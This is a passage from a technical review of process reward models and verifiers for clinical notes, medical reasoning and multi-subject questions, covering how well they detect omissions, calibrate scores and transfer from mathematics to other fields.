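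About a third of the facts a physician considered essential were missing, which is a serious result, and a claim checker would have caught none of those omissions. But MedFactEval can't detect the omission of a fourth important fact that nobody listed. The physicians also chose the facts from the original discharge summary, so they were unlikely to list anything its author had forgotten.

### Why omissions are hard to detect

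The scribe error rates cited earlier come from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The omission rate is a share of transcript sentences and the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences, so their ratio doesn't show how many times more common omissions are. Estimates of how common omissions are vary widely. In the audits that Fox and colleagues reviewed, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors, but in their own census the figure was 23%. Reviewing standards could account for much of the gap. When Fox and colleagues had a model review the same suspected errors of all kinds under a strict instruction and then a lenient one, the share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

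Some omissions are legitimate, since a note is supposed to be shorter than the conversation. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* reports that the most frequent omissions are psychosocial context, normal findings and symptoms the patient reported. Whether a missing normal finding matters depends on the patient's problem.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who work at an AI-evaluation company, tested whether judges can detect omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. The flawed note either lacked a known fact or contained something added or altered. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the other, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

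Asking the judges to check for completeness mostly made them flag more notes, whether or not anything was missing. With this added to its instruction, a yes-or-no judge flagged 40.3% of incomplete notes, up from 9.6%, but also 31.8% of clean notes, up from 8.9%. Fox and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that an omission leaves no text to point at. *Artificial Authority*, a review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes a related study of medical answers in which five open models averaged 98% accuracy in judging agreement with scientific consensus but 68% in judging whether content was missing.

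Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. For the cough visit, the list would include the reaction to penicillin, and the search would not find it in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of clean notes. Another, which did everything in one prompt, flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, so even the more sensitive version missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes. Both versions did poorly when the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, and 32% of the facts in the clean notes appeared more than once.

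The test somewhat favours this method because the researchers also built the benchmark by listing facts. A cruder fact-checking method with its own prompts ordered the pairs about as well, which suggests that the gain is not just an artefact. The eight designs also ran without extended reasoning, and almost all the tests used one family of models. A judge from another family detected about 20% of omissions with few false alarms, but it too was much better at detecting additions and alterations.

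The Mayo Clinic scorer's completeness steps require it to answer the same kind of open question that these judges answered badly. Its training on thousands of incomplete notes might help, but Wang and colleagues did not report how many omissions it found.

### What a blank means

A checker must also decide how to interpret findings that aren't mentioned. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* (Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues, October 2026) studied this problem with two models. The first filled in a checklist of twelve possible findings from a chest X-ray. The second, the checker, received only the checklist and a sentence such as "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs), and decided whether the checklist supported the sentence. Training rewarded the first model for each correct verdict by the checker,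 but the first model often left findings blank.

The study measured improvement by the Youden index, the share of correct sentences accepted plus the share of false sentences rejected, minus one. Two checkers then read the same saved checklists in two formats. One format left blanks as they were, and the other listed the findings in a fixed order and filled every blank with "absent".

| Checker | Gain with blanks kept | Gain with blanks entered as absent |
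|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 3.8 points | 6.0 points |
| An independent medical model | 7.0 points | 3.1 points |

The choice of format determined which checker showed more improvement from training, even though the images and the trained model were the same. Neither checker's change was statistically clear on its own, but the two changes differed by 6.2 points (interval 2.0 to 10.5), and by 7.7 points on new patients. Most of the effect came from the added statements that findings were absent, not from the fixed order.

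When the checklist left a finding blank and the label marked it absent, one of eight checkers accepted 1% of sentences denying the finding and another accepted 97%. Entering blanks as absent brought nearly all the checkers to at least 97%. But those checkers then also accepted at least 90% of false denials, because findings the first model had missed now appeared on the checklist as absent. Penalising blanks during training produced complete checklists but no detectable gain in the Youden index. The labels came from software that processed the original reports, so none of these figures measures agreement with a radiologist looking at the image.

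Omissions in clinical notes are also ambiguous. If a note doesn't mention allergies, the patient may have none, the doctor may not have asked, or the scribe may have left out the answer. A claim checker that treats a missing entry as "none" would approve a later summary stating that the patient has no allergies.

### Which unit suits which question

These methods differ mainly in the unit they judge. Claim checking has two rows here because checking the note's claims against the record detects different errors from checking the note for required facts.

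| Unit | Locates an error? | Catches an omission? | Weighs importance? | Needs labelled training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | No, only its kind | As a low mark for thoroughness | Partly, through the scale | No, but needs physicians' marks for validation |
| Claim in the note | Yes, often to a phrase | No | No | No |
| Required fact | Yes, if missing or contradicted | Yes, if it is on the list | Yes, if someone ranks or selects the facts | No, but someone must make the list |
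| Sentence, scored by a PRM | Yes, to a sentence | Only with added completeness steps | No | Yes |
| Whole note | No | Sometimes, without naming it | Only implicitly | Yes for an ORM, no for a prompted judge |

A judge can name a specific error when it explains its score for an attribute or a whole note, but a reader can't identify the error from the score alone.

Judging importance is hard to automate in any of these designs. Fox and colleagues found that two leading models hardly agreed on how serious a missing detail was, with a kappa of 0.18. With a written rubric, models from two families reached 0.66. Clinicians still have to write the rubric, just as they have to pick MedFactEval's key facts.

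None of these studies compared a trained PRM with a rubric judge or a claim checker on the same notes. Fox and colleagues tested 18 judge set-ups but no PRM, and Wang and colleagues compared their PRM with prompted models that had no detailed rubric and didn't check individual claims. The studies' headline figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The PRM's 98.8% is the share of conversations for which it ranked the good note first, Croxford and colleagues' 0.818 measures consistency with physicians' marks, MedFactEval's 81% is agreement corrected for chance, and VeriFact's 92.7% is agreement without that correction. Fox and colleagues have released their pairs of notes, so the methods could be compared directly on omissions, but only for the Assessment and Plan and with notes in the format the PRM was trained on.

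## Medical reasoning: checking steps against guidelines and patient records

A clinical note reports a visit, so one can check most of its sentences against the conversation. Medical reasoning uses a patient's details to reach a diagnosis, a treatment or an exam answer. For the man with the cough, the argument might be that he takes lisinopril, that lisinopril can cause a dry cough, that the lack of fever makes an infection less likely, and that the drug is therefore the probable cause. One can check the first step against the conversation, but checking the second requires knowledge of pharmacology. The conclusion could be wrong even if every earlier step is true. A scorer for these steps therefore needs medical knowledge as well as the patient's details.

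### Scoring steps with documents at hand

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, supply the knowledge by searching medical texts. They built their scorer as follows:

1. A language model writes 16 solutions to each of about 11,700 exam questions, mostly from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam.
2. A search system uses the question and a solution as its query. It retrieves 100 passages from each of four collections (clinical guidelines, textbooks, the reference work StatPearls and a corpus on rare diseases), then ranks all 400 and keeps the best 32.
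3. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the passages, the question, the correct answer and the solution, and marks each step 1 or 0.
4. Llama-3.1 8B learns to predict these marks from as many passages as fit in 3,072 tokens, the question and the solution, without the correct answer.

In one question, a 46-year-old woman has double vision, bulging eyes and signs of an overactive thyroid. The solution correctly links her eye symptoms to her thyroid, but its fifth step attributes them to an overactive sympathetic nervous system, which leads to the wrong answer. According to a retrieved passage, any overactive thyroid can make the eyelids retract, but double vision points to Graves' disease. Gemini marked the first two steps correct and the last two incorrect, as human experts did. The *Math-Shepherd* method gave the first two steps low labels because continuations from them rarely reached the right answer.

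The team compared both kinds of label with experts' marks on 180 steps. Gemini's labels had a correlation of 0.74 with the experts' marks on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. For the labels from completions, the correlation fell from 0.70 on easy questions to 0.31 on hard ones when the labels were hard, and from 0.64 to 0.34 when they were soft. But the 180 steps came from only six questions. The Gemini method also still depends on an answer key, because the team gave Gemini the correct answer and told it to fail any explanation that didn't match.

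### Gains over a simple vote

Yun and colleagues score each solution by its lowest step score, then choose an answer by best-of-N or a weighted vote. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions, with Llama-3.1 8B generating 64 solutions per question. MedS³ is an earlier medical PRM whose labels also come from completions.

| Scorer | Best-of-64 (%) | Weighted vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
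| Hard labels from completions | 67.5 | 70.6 |
| Soft labels from completions | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| MedS³ | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| Med-PRM | 72.4 | 72.7 |

A single solution averaged 64.8% and an ordinary majority vote 70.0%, so Med-PRM improved on majority voting by about two and a half points. The paper's headline improvement, up to 13.5%, uses a single solution as the baseline. Its best MedQA result came from Meerkat, a medical model, which averaged 66.7% with one solution, 76.0% with a majority vote and 80.4% with the weighted vote, so about two-thirds of the gain came from voting alone.

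A version of the scorer without retrieved passages already beat the ones trained on completion labels, and adding the passages improved it further. A weakness is that the system searches only once. When it scores new solutions, it includes one of them, chosen at random, in the search query. If that solution pursues the wrong disease, the passages may concern the wrong disease too. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that can search repeatedly while it checks a solution. They used Med-PRM's data but discarded the step labels. Their verifier writes a critique and gives one verdict on the whole solution.

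Guidelines can also supply rules or rubrics for checking steps. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou use a program to check steps in judging a medical study's risk of bias, a task whose criteria are spelled out in guidelines. *FaithMed* (2026) instead uses rubrics from evidence-based medicine and applies only the parts relevant to each step. For example, it scores a search step on how well it acquires evidence, and a step that follows a search on how well it appraises and applies what the search found.

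### Fourteen kinds of error

Exam accuracy is an indirect test of whether a scorer can find bad steps. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a direct test, *MedPRMBench*, from 6,500 medical questions, each with a sound argument and a flawed one. Experts had written the sound argument for 57% of the questions. Language models wrote the rest, and the team kept only model-written arguments that reached the right answer. Models then inserted one to three of fourteen kinds of error, and a program compared the two versions to confirm which steps had changed. On average, a flawed argument has 9.6 steps, of which about 3.3 are bad.

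The team also trained a scorer, starting from the open model Qwen3-8B, on similar arguments for other questions. It found some kinds of error far more reliably than others:

| Kind of error | Example | Bad steps found |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | Confusing milligrams with micrograms | 97.5% |
| Invented information | Calling a kidney test normal when the question gives no result | 86.4% |
| Unsafe step | High-dose anti-inflammatory drugs for a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner | 68.8% |
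| Conflict with the evidence | Amoxicillin despite a recorded penicillin allergy | 67.2% |
| Missing prerequisite | A scan with contrast dye and no mention of checking the kidneys | 53.4% |

The low figure for missing prerequisites is consistent with other judges' trouble with omissions, although here the scorer can at least mark down the step that needed the missing check.

Eighty-six practising physicians reviewed the arguments and the error labels. Two physicians who independently labelled the same 1,000 arguments agreed on 85% of steps, with a kappa of 0.69. The physicians also found mistakes in 12% of the supposedly sound arguments, and in 18% of those written by experts. Any method that assumes its good texts are correct, as the clinical-note recipe does, could miss such mistakes. Without the physicians' corrections, the trained scorer found 70% of bad steps instead of 77%, and wrongly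 flagged 5.6% of sound arguments instead of 2.1%.

Language models voted on the physicians' corrections, and the team dropped 1,600 of 14,981 items because the vote went against the physician. This may have removed some careless corrections, but it may also have removed errors that only a physician would recognise.

### Mathematical scorers on medical steps

PRMScore, the main score on this benchmark, is the average of two $F_1$ scores, one for finding bad steps and one for recognising good ones. A scorer that marks every step as good gets 38.5.

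| Scorer | Type | PRMScore | Bad steps found | Good steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the benchmark's own data | Medical PRM | 86.6 | 75.7% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | General model | 75.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General model | 73.7 | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Mathematical PRM | 62.7 | 31.7% | 94.5% |
| Med-PRM | Medical PRM | 56.1 | 83.8% | 39.9% |
| Meditron3-8B | Medical model | 46.8 | 9.7% | 96.4% |
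| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Mathematical PRM | 43.3 | 4.7% | 99.7% |
| RLHFlow-Llama3.1-8B-PRM | Mathematical PRM | 42.5 | 5.5% | 94.7% |

The top scorer had an advantage because it learned from errors made by the same procedure. The general models' scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-5.4 reached about 80.5 on a subset of 800 questions when asked to give each step a validity score.

The mathematical PRMs missed most of the medical errors. Wu and colleagues tested six, first checking whether each came close to its published results on ProcessBench. Three did not, so the team withheld their medical results, since low scores might have reflected a software problem rather than a failure to transfer. Of the three that passed, the best found less than a third of the bad steps. The PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels found fewer than one in twenty, although human labels had produced the model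 best at finding errors in the Alibaba comparison on mathematics.

In the other direction, the scorer trained on the medical benchmark reached an $F_1$ of 55.3 on ProcessBench without any mathematical step labels, close to the PRM800K scorer's 56.4 but well below the best mathematical PRM's 73.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that medical training transfers to mathematics better than mathematical training does to medicine.

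That conclusion is less secure than the individual results. The medical scorer started from a general model that may already have been good at mathematics, while two of the mathematical PRMs started from a model specialised in mathematics, which may have been weak in medicine. When the team trained Llama-3.1 8B on the same medical data, it scored slightly higher on medicine (87.2) but only 25.2 on ProcessBench, so the starting model evidently matters a great deal. On *PRMBench*, the other mathematical test, the medical scorer found only 24.7% of the bad steps, a lower share than the best mathematical PRM found in medicine. A fair test of asymmetry would train one copy of the same model on each subject and test each copy on the other subject.

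Med-PRM scored low for a different reason. It flagged most of the good steps as well as the bad ones. One reason may be that its training defined a bad step differently from the benchmark. It was trained to mark down explanations that didn't match the correct answer, while the benchmark counts specific faults, some of which don't change the answer. The same difference may explain why Med-PRM is better at choosing answers. On MedQA, with Llama-3.1 solutions, its best-of-64 choices beat majority voting by 77.0% to 74.9%. In Wu and colleagues' own test with the same generator, their scorer lost to voting by 73.1% to 75.1%. It helped only when used to weight votes, adding 0.2 to 1.1 points across six tests.

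Wu and colleagues also replaced each question with one about another patient but left the argument unchanged. Their scorer's verdict stayed the same for 97% of steps. Roughly four-fifths of all the steps were good for the original question, and many of these must have misdescribed the new patient, yet the scorer evidently still passed most of them. Xu and colleagues found similar behavior in mathematical scorers when they removed the question.

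### A verifier for clinical rationales

A real patient's record can run to 100,000 tokens, with the relevant facts scattered across years, whereas an exam question puts them all in a paragraph or two. *EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reads such records and predicts death within a year of leaving hospital, or a later diagnosis of autism or ADHD. The system selects the passages that contributed most to the prediction, and a language model then writes a rationale. For each factor, the rationale gives a quotation, a citation, brief reasoning and an attribution score, which shows how strongly the passage raised or lowered the predicted risk.

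A simple program checks the quotations against the record. A trained verifier then checks each step of the rationale against the selected passages, so it cannot detect important evidence outside them.

To train the verifier, Li and colleagues adapted the clinical-note method of inserting errors into good texts. They treated three rationales for each of 1,800 patients as correct and had GPT-4o-mini write thirty flawed versions of each rationale, for a total of 167,400 examples including the originals. Each flawed version has errors in three to seven steps, and the errors are of five types. The examples below are invented and based on a rationale that cites a child's birth at 32 weeks as a risk factor for ADHD.

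| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Adds that the mother smoked, which the evidence doesn't mention |
| Factual inaccuracy | Changes 32 weeks to 36 |
| Unhelpfulness | Says only that "early factors may be relevant" |
| Attribution distortion | Changes the factor's score from +0.28 to −0.28 |
| Provenance break | Cites a different note as the source |

Attribution distortion and provenance break are new and specific to this kind of document. The team also deleted steps from some rationales to train separate completeness checks.

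The clinical-note scorer gives each step only a plus or a minus. This verifier divides its probability among seven labels: correct, the five error types, and a general "negative" label meant for the completeness checks. The general label tends to absorb about half of the probability, so taking the most likely label identified the right type only 63.7% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore decide first whether a step is bad, then compare only the five types:

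$$P(\text{type } e \mid \text{bad}) = \frac{p_e}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} p_j}$$

Suppose the general label has a probability of 0.52, "correct" has 0.08, factual inaccuracy 0.25, hallucination 0.10 and the other three types 0.05 together. The general label would be the most probable, but among the five types factual inaccuracy has 0.25 out of 0.40, or 63%. With this method, the verifier named the right type for 88.2% of flagged steps. A reader who sees "factual inaccuracy" knows to check a number or a date, but couldn't tell that from a low score alone. Some of these errors don't need a learned verifier, because a program could compare an attribution score or a citation directly with the original.

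### From raw scores to probabilities

The verifier's raw scores put steps in a good order but were useless as probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 0.780. Li and colleagues corrected them by Platt calibration, which fits a curve with two parameters to steps whose labels are known:

$$\hat p = \sigma\big(a \cdot \mathrm{logit}(p) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

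Here $p$ is the raw probability that a step is correct, $a$ stretches or compresses the differences between scores, and $b$ moves all the scores up or down. The fitted values were $a = 1.648$ and $b = 10.41$. For a raw score of 0.005, the logit is −5.29. Multiplying by $a$ gives −8.72, adding $b$ gives 1.69, and the sigmoid of 1.69 is 0.84.

| Raw score | Calibrated score | Flagged below 0.5? |
|---|---|---|
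| 0.020 | 0.98 | No |
| 0.005 | 0.84 | No |
| 0.002 | 0.54 | No |
| 0.001 | 0.27 | Yes |

Without calibration, a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged all four steps. Calibration keeps the steps in the same order, so it can't help a scorer that doesn't rank good steps above bad ones. It may matter for the mathematical PRMs, however, because Wu and colleagues applied the PRMs' usual threshold of 0.5 to medical steps. Some of the missed errors may have scored lower than the good steps without falling below 0.5.

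After calibration, the error fell to 0.028, and the verifier had an $F_1$ of 0.947 and an AUROC of 0.978. Li and colleagues fitted the curve and measured the result on the same 200 patients. This probably made the result look only slightly better, because the curve has just two parameters and they barely changed when refitted on different subsets.

A change in the error rate would do more harm. About one in five steps in the calibration data seem to have been wrong. Suppose only one in fifty is wrong in a clinic's rationales, while the score distributions for correct and incorrect steps stay the same. The odds that a step is correct then rise by a factor of $(49/1)/(4/1) \approx 12$, so a step with a calibrated score of 0.5 would have a 92% chance of being correct. The clinic would get many false alarms unless it recalibrated the verifier on its own documents.

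### The method transferred, with a weaker result on real errors

Li and colleagues score a whole rationale by multiplying its calibrated step scores. The original rationale scored higher than its spoiled version in 98.8% of pairs. As with the clinical-note scorer, this figure doesn't measure the share of errors the verifier finds, since each spoiled version has at least three errors. The team also leaves the completeness checks out of the product, so the score doesn't penalise omissions.

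The verifier did much less well on natural errors. For each of 300 patients, a language model wrote ten rationales, the verifier ranked them, and GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning in each followed from its quotations. The top-ranked rationales passed 56.7% of the time, compared with about 53% for all rationales and 42.3% for the lowest-ranked. The verifier could therefore help to discard the worst of ten drafts, but these results are weak evidence that it can pick the best. GPT-4o's verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Li and colleagues describe the verifier as a preliminary screening tool.

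The rationales treated as correct may be part of the problem. In the team's main evaluation, the stage that wrote them produced rationales that passed all 22 checks of quotation and reasoning for only 53% to 65% of the mortality patients, depending on the language model. A single failed check is enough to fail a rationale, so most individual steps were probably sound, but some of the training labels must be wrong.

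EviGen is evidence that the clinical-note method transfers to a new kind of document. Li and colleagues, a different team, used the method to train a verifier for rationales that finds planted errors well. They could reuse mainly the procedure for making flawed examples and training on them, but had to choose new error types, build a new format and recalibrate the scores. Because they trained a new model on new data and never tested the clinical-note scorer on their rationales, their results don't show whether the scorer itself transfers.

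## Fourteen academic subjects: do step scores transfer from mathematics?

Medicine might be an unusually hard test for a mathematical scorer, because so many of its steps depend on facts that can't be derived. Zeng and colleagues tested a wider range of subjects in a 2025 paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They drew 150 questions in each of 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions, and removed 41 duplicates. Llama-3.1 8B then wrote 128 step-by-step solutions to each remaining question.

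### A vote weighted by step scores

In a weighted vote, each solution counts for as much as its score, which here is its lowest step score:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j:\,a_j = a} A_{\min}\big(\mathrm{PRM}(S_j)\big)$$

where $a_j$ is the answer that solution $S_j$ reaches. Suppose three solutions answer B, with lowest scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two answer C, with 0.8 and 0.7. B wins a plain majority vote by three to two, but C wins the weighted vote by 1.5 to 0.7.

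The table shows how many percentage points each scorer added to the plain vote with 16 solutions per question. The first two scorers were trained only on mathematics. Zeng and colleagues trained VersaPRM on all 14 subjects.

| Subject | Plain vote (%) | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.73 | +4.80 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.34 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
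| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.46 | +2.00 | +7.46 |
| Business | 61.3 | +0.87 | +1.68 | +3.16 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.00 | +0.31 | +4.62 |
| Health | 63.4 | +0.57 | +0.14 | +2.14 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.31 | +0.35 | +7.93 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.67 | +0.20 | +1.47 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.13 | +0.34 | +4.30 |

Even in the published version, the abstract puts Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM's gain on law at 1.3%. The detailed results give 0.35 points for that scorer and 1.31 for Math-Shepherd, so the abstract seems to report Math-Shepherd's result under the wrong name. The correction strengthens the paper's case, since a gain of 0.35 points on 145 law questions equals about half a question.

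VersaPRM gained 7.93 points in law and 4.30 in philosophy from the same solutions, so the small gains in those subjects were not due to a lack of right answers to find. A subject's distance from mathematics doesn't fully explain the results either. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM gained 1.68 points in business, which the researchers class as far from mathematics, and only 0.33 in computer science, which they class as close. Many business questions require a calculation, and that may matter more than the name of the subject.

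A weighted vote also penalizes a poor scorer only slightly. A scorer that can't judge legal reasoning will tend to give all the solutions similar scores, which leaves the plain vote almost unchanged, so we would expect a useless scorer to produce a gain near zero. In best-of-N, the scorer alone picks the solution, so poor scores can do more harm. When the mathematical scorers were used this way, they failed to beat the plain vote in any group of subjects outside mathematics, including the group with physics and chemistry. This result is more relevant to notes and reports, which usually can't be put to a vote.

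Zeng and colleagues list Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM as trained on PRM800K. That would make it the scorer that found fewer than one in twenty bad steps on the medical benchmark. Its gain of 0.14 points in health is consistent with that result.

VersaPRM was trained on questions from the same 14 subjects it was tested on, so its gains don't show that a scorer works on subjects it wasn't trained on. It gained little in history, even though its training included history questions. Its gains also may not depend on step labels. Lee and colleagues examined this by comparing four kinds of scorer on the same subjects.

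### Labels that needed the answer key

To train VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B write 16 solutions to each of 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions, which gave 84,098 usable solutions. Llama-3.1 70B then read each solution alongside the correct answer and looked for the first step that was wrong, hard to verify, off topic or likely to lead to a dead end. It found such a bad step in 47,163 solutions. The researchers labelled the steps before the bad step as good and discarded those after it.

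The researchers checked a sample by hand, reading 30 solutions that the model had passed and 60 that it had faulted. They agreed with the model on 83% of the passed solutions and 70% of the faulted ones, and estimate that about 75% of all the solutions are correctly labelled.

Then they repeated the labelling without the definitions or the answer key. Agreement on the first group fell from 83% (25 solutions) to 7% (2 solutions), so the model must have reported errors in nearly all the sound solutions. Agreement on the second group fell only from 70% to 62%, as expected from a labeller that reports errors in almost every solution.

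The researchers removed the definitions of a bad step and the answer key together, so their result doesn't show whether the method would work on documents without a key. It is possible to define a bad step in a clinical note or a research report, but not to supply a correct answer. If the definitions mattered most, the method would still work on these documents, but if the key mattered most, it might not. For a clinical note, a recorded conversation can replace part of the key. It shows whether the patient takes 10 mg or 20 mg, but not whether he should change drugs. A report on an open research question has even less to check against.

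A current model would probably need the key less. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) tested whether several general models could find the first bad step in 100 logical arguments of seven to ten steps. GPT-4o found it in 16% of them, GPT-5 in 57.5% and Gemini 3.1 in 82.5%. But these arguments include all their premises, whereas a labeller working on law or medicine also needs facts from outside the text.

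The answer key may also have influenced what VersaPRM learned. The instructions count a step as bad if it contradicts the correct answer, and the last step of every solution states an answer. A scorer can therefore do well by recognising wrong answers, because under the minimum rule a low score on the last step gives the whole solution a low score. The 14-subject test measures only how often the vote picks the right answer, so it can't show whether VersaPRM is recognising wrong answers or finding faulty reasoning.

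### Varied subjects and injected errors

Zeng and colleagues tested whether VersaPRM had improved simply by getting used to multiple-choice questions. They trained one scorer on the mathematics part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The second scorer did better outside mathematics and slightly better in mathematics too. Both scorers saw the same number of multiple-choice questions, so familiarity with the format can't explain the difference.

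Both scorers started from a model already trained on PRM800K, so further training on mathematics may have added little. This could also explain the result in mathematics. The experiment supports adding other subjects to a scorer that has already learned from mathematics, but it doesn't show that training on varied data from the start would be better.

VersaPRM did worse when built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics than when built on Llama, which the researchers attribute to the Qwen model's weaker general knowledge. The same difference in starting models complicated the comparison between medical and mathematical scorers.

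Zeng and colleagues also had Llama-3.1 70B rewrite steps of sound solutions to introduce one of five kinds of error, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a misreading of the question. This produced 73,829 more bad steps, but adding them to the training data did not significantly improve the scorer. In an appendix, however, they note that the added steps could help the weighted vote in subjects far from mathematics.

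This is weak evidence against the method used for clinical notes, where injected errors were the only source of bad steps. VersaPRM's training data already had 47,163 solutions with natural errors, so adding artificial ones was less useful.

### Scoring a step against the one before it

Most PRMs read the whole solution up to the step they score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextPRM*, a group based mainly at Beihang University in China, gave their scorer only the question, the previous step and the current one:

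$$r_t = \mathrm{PRM}(x, s_{t-1}, s_t)$$

The scorer is meant to judge whether each step follows sensibly from the last, on the theory that good reasoning looks similar in every subject even though the facts differ. It uses the same starting model and training solutions as VersaPRM, but GPT-4o-mini relabelled the steps by new criteria, which included logical fallacies, misreadings of the question and irrelevant turns.

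The new labels are much stricter. GPT-4o-mini flagged a bad step in 25% of the solutions that had no errors under the old labels, and it placed the first error earlier in 57% of the others. Some of the new flags are probably false alarms, since Zeng and colleagues, in their own check, had disputed only 17% of the solutions marked as sound.

In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, the new scorer beat the plain vote by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM and about 0.5 for the mathematical scorers. Best-of-N gave a gain of 6.3 points, which is more encouraging for documents. In mathematics, the new scorer did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM.

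This improvement required both changes. Outside mathematics, the new input alone added 1.07 points to VersaPRM's accuracy and the new labels alone added 0.84, but together they added 4.3. The researchers' explanation is that labels have to match the information in the scorer's input. An old label might depend on something six steps back, which a scorer with a two-step window has no access to.

The most direct evidence of transfer comes from scorers that learned from one subject and then faced all of them:

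| Training subject | Average gain over the plain vote (points) |
|---|---|
| Psychology | 3.6 |
| Philosophy | 3.4 |
| Health | 2.9 |
| Physics | 1.7 |
| History | 1.2 |

The first three did better than VersaPRM, which was trained on every subject and gained an average of 2.7 points outside mathematics and related subjects. *ContextPRM* attributes the pattern to logic, describing psychology, philosophy and health as "logic-intensive" and history and physics as "knowledge-intensive". That grouping seems to have been made after the results were known, because few people would call health more logical than physics. The paper suggests more convincingly that all these scorers had already learned from mathematics, so they had the most left to learn from the subjects least like it.

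The new scorer judges factual accuracy as well as coherence. In a question about which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation, the right answer is riboflavin, but one solution says that biotin is crucial to the process. That step follows smoothly from the one before it but is false. The new scorer gave it 0.01 and VersaPRM gave it 0.98, so the new scorer must have used knowledge of biochemistry. The new scorer's labels also count factual errors as bad.

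The scorer did worse where it lacked the relevant knowledge. In one law question, three friends fight a sports fan. One punches him and another hits him with a bottle, but the fan doesn't know which of them used the bottle. According to one solution, he can't recover damages for the head injury from the man who punched him, because he can't prove who struck the blow. This overlooks the rule that people who act together can share liability. The scorer gave the faulty step 0.98, the conclusion drawn from it 0.49 and the final answer 0.11. Ranking solutions by their minimum step score would still have moved this one down, but anyone using the scores to find the mistake would have looked at the wrong step.

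A two-step window would take little compute on a long document, but it suits an argument better than a note. The return date in the cough note doesn't follow from the choice of drug, so there is little coherence to judge between those lines. The window would also miss a contradiction between the third and thirtieth paragraphs of a report.

### Labels from formal logic

Formal logic offers labels that need neither an answer key nor a labelling model. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, call their method FoVer. A language model writes a solution in formal notation, and a program checks each step. They used Z3, which can determine whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, and Isabelle, which checks mathematical proofs. For a logical step that draws a conclusion $c$ from premises $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the label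 is

$$y_t = 1 \iff p_1 \land \dots \land p_m \land \lnot c \ \text{ cannot all be true}$$

Suppose we have three premises: (1) if it rains, the road is wet; (2) if the road is wet, the match is off; and (3) it is raining. A step that infers from premises 1 and 3 that the road is wet passes. A step that infers from premise 1 and the wet road that the match is off fails. Its conclusion is true, but depends on premise 2, which the step doesn't use.

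The researchers labelled 40,000 steps this way, half of them wrong, and trained two small models on them. They compared each with the same model before training, using 250 questions for the larger test sets. The last three rows of the table show accuracy when the model picks one solution out of seven.

| Test | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bad steps in mathematics (AUROC on ProcessBench) | 0.674 → 0.773 | 0.759 → 0.858 |
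| Whether one sentence follows from another (%) | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Puzzles about schedules, swapped objects and sorting words (%) | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |
| MMLU-Pro questions without mathematics (%) | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |

Llama improved most on tasks that resemble logic exercises and declined on the academic questions, where a step is more likely to fail because of a factual error. Training a scorer on formal checks can't help it much with those errors, because the checks test whether a step follows from its premises, not whether the premises are true.

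The PRM800K scorer reached 62.0% on the academic questions, clearly better than the untrained Qwen model. This does not necessarily conflict with its poor results in the 14-subject test, because the baselines differ. Kamoi and colleagues compared it with an untrained model's choices, while Zeng and colleagues compared it with a majority vote, which is often harder to beat.

Formal training can also make a scorer too strict about minor details. When a solution rounded 5.444 to 5.44 in an intermediate step, the Llama model gave the step 1.00 before training and 0.68 after. This strictness would be a nuisance in clinical notes, where writers routinely round and abbreviate.

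Chi and Wang also started from formal logic, but their scorer transferred only weakly to mathematics. They built correct chains of reasoning, changed one step, and used a logic program to confirm that the changed step didn't follow from the earlier ones. They then recalculated the later steps as if the error were true, so the argument stayed consistent after it, and translated everything into ordinary language. Recalculating the later steps avoids the obvious contradictions that can remain when a single sentence is swapped in a clinical note.

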